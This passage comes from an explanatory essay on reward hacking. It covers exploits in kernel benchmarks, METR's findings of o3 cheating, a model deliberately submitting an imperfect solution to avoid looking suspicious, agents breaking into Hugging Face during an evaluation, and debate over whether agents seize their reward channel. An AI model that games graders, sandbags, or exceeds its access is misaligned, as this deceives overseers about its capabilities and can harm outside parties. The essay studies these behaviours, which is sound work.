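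By score alone, the false 2.0 beats the honest 1.67, just as the grey roofs beat the wells in chantiel's planning loop. Here the cause was a software edit, and the hardware worked correctly. Because the archive records every change, the researchers could read the edit that produced the perfect score. They had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found this kind of cheating more common when the code was visible. However, they describe only one case in detail and give no rates.

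Sakana AI, a Japanese company, ran into the same problem while searching for faster programs. Its AI CUDA Engineer uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on a graphics card. It checks that each kernel gives the right output, measures its speed, and uses the best ones to produce more. In February 2025 the company claimed that its kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than standard code, but outsiders could not confirm this. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the check for correct output in a number of cases.

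The weakness was in the evaluation software, so this is not a case of Rowhammer or a faulty chip. But the search made the evaluator give a high score to a program that might not work, and the company published the result before noticing the problem.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, the company's researchers later tested their improved system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Its kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as standard code, but 1.49 times as fast when tasks with loopholes were excluded. Some cheating kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and a few scores that large can dominate an average.

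The researchers also trained language models to spot faulty kernels before running them. These checkers were right between 73% and 82% of the time, depending on the kind of error. They save time on obvious failures but still miss many errors that a long search could find.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a similar case on the same benchmark, in which reinforcement learning produced a reported 18-fold speed-up although the calculations ran no faster than before. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for kernels, automatic checks rejected 589 submissions from AI agents as exploits, or 14.5% of the total. These figures exclude any exploits the checks missed.

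These systems had more information than the searches that evolved circuits from scores alone, because a language model can read code and guess where an evaluator is weak. This weakens the argument that an optimiser cannot target flaws in its evaluator because it has access only to inputs and scores. That argument may still hold for hardware flaws, which code does not describe.

### What evaluators have found

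In June 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models were cheating in its ordinary evaluations, though nobody had trained them to cheat for an experiment. METR found that o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on one set of general tasks and in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks. METR thought the rates differed mainly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

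METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. So it could identify the behaviour as cheating, at least when asked. METR's counts of cheating include only the cases it noticed, so they would miss any successful deception.

Developers have reported similar behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a case in which the model got correct answers without permission, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader was likely to check and adapted their work to it.

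Cheating also makes a model's capability harder to measure. METR usually measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In its June 2026 account of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says the result depends on how it scores the runs in which the model cheated, and it does not regard its figures as robust. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 35. Its success rate is 65% if cheating counts as success, 45% if cheating counts as failure, and about 56% (45 of 80) if the 20 runs are discarded. Only the 45% rate is below METR's 50% threshold, and nobody knows how many of the 20 tasks the model could have solved honestly.

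The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an evaluation of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

That motive is inferred from what the agents did and wrote. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often does not match its final action neatly, so they measured the effect of changing a model's beliefs. Nobody can do this for an incident that has already happened.

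### Whether trained models pursue reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that a capable enough agent will try to take control of its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience is equally consistent with its reward being the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

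An agent can test which hypothesis is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per round, 1,000 rounds remain, and the agent considers the hypotheses equally likely. The agent gives up at most 0.7 by running the test. If the reward depends on what the camera sees, the agent can earn 1 in each of the other 999 rounds, which is 0.3 more than honest work earns. The expected gain is 0.5 × 999 × 0.3, or about 150, so the agent runs the test. If the trick works, the agent then has a reason to stop anyone from removing the paper, and it may use more and more resources to prevent this.

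The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and it must plan rationally under uncertainty. It must not strongly favour the intended hypothesis from the start. It must lose little by experimenting, and people must be unable to prevent the interference. Cohen and colleagues defend these assumptions but accept that some may be false.

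*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves a simpler result, similar to Everitt and colleagues' result for hedonistic agents. If controlling the reward channel always yields the maximum reward and honest work always yields less, the best policy is to control the channel at every step. The proof assumes that the agent optimises the reward it observes.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes this starting point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). During training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust a model, strengthening whatever processes in the model led to the reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may end up caring about rubbish, or having a set of habits for dealing with it, and need not have any concept of reward. If it never pressed its own reward button during training, the training never strengthened button-pressing.

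Such a robot might later work out that pressing the button would give it endless reward. But it would also foresee that the reward would change what it wants, so it would have a reason to avoid the button, much as Omohundro's chess player refuses to start collecting stamps. Turner claims that people should not assume a trained model will pursue reward, not that it never can.

The agents in REALab fit either account. Moving the blocks brought a high reward during training, so training reinforced that behavior, whether or not the agents had anything like a concept of reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Sakana's search provide little evidence for either account, because their selection loops keep high-scoring programs regardless of the models' goals.

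Denison and colleagues' result is harder to explain by habit, because the model's training had never included rewriting its reward. The training had included related kinds of cheating, but the model went on to rewrite its reward in only about one trial in 700. This is far from the consistent tampering that Cohen and colleagues expect of an advanced agent.

The experiment with o3 gives them more support. Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's distinction and count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. By that standard, the late version of o3 sought reward much more than the early one. When the researchers changed the model's beliefs about who rewards what, its behaviour changed too. At least some training therefore produces models that act on their beliefs about their grader.

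The experiment does not show why a model seeks the grader's approval. The model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid having its goals changed, and the test counts both as reward-seeking. A model may also think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. A model that breaks a promise to satisfy a grader has not tried to take control of the grader. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went further, since finding out how a scorer works resembles the test with the piece of paper, but we don't know what they would have done with the knowledge.

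Turner's argument is less reassuring about a planner like the one in chantiel's example, which ranks plans by the score its evaluator returns, whether or not reward is one of its goals.
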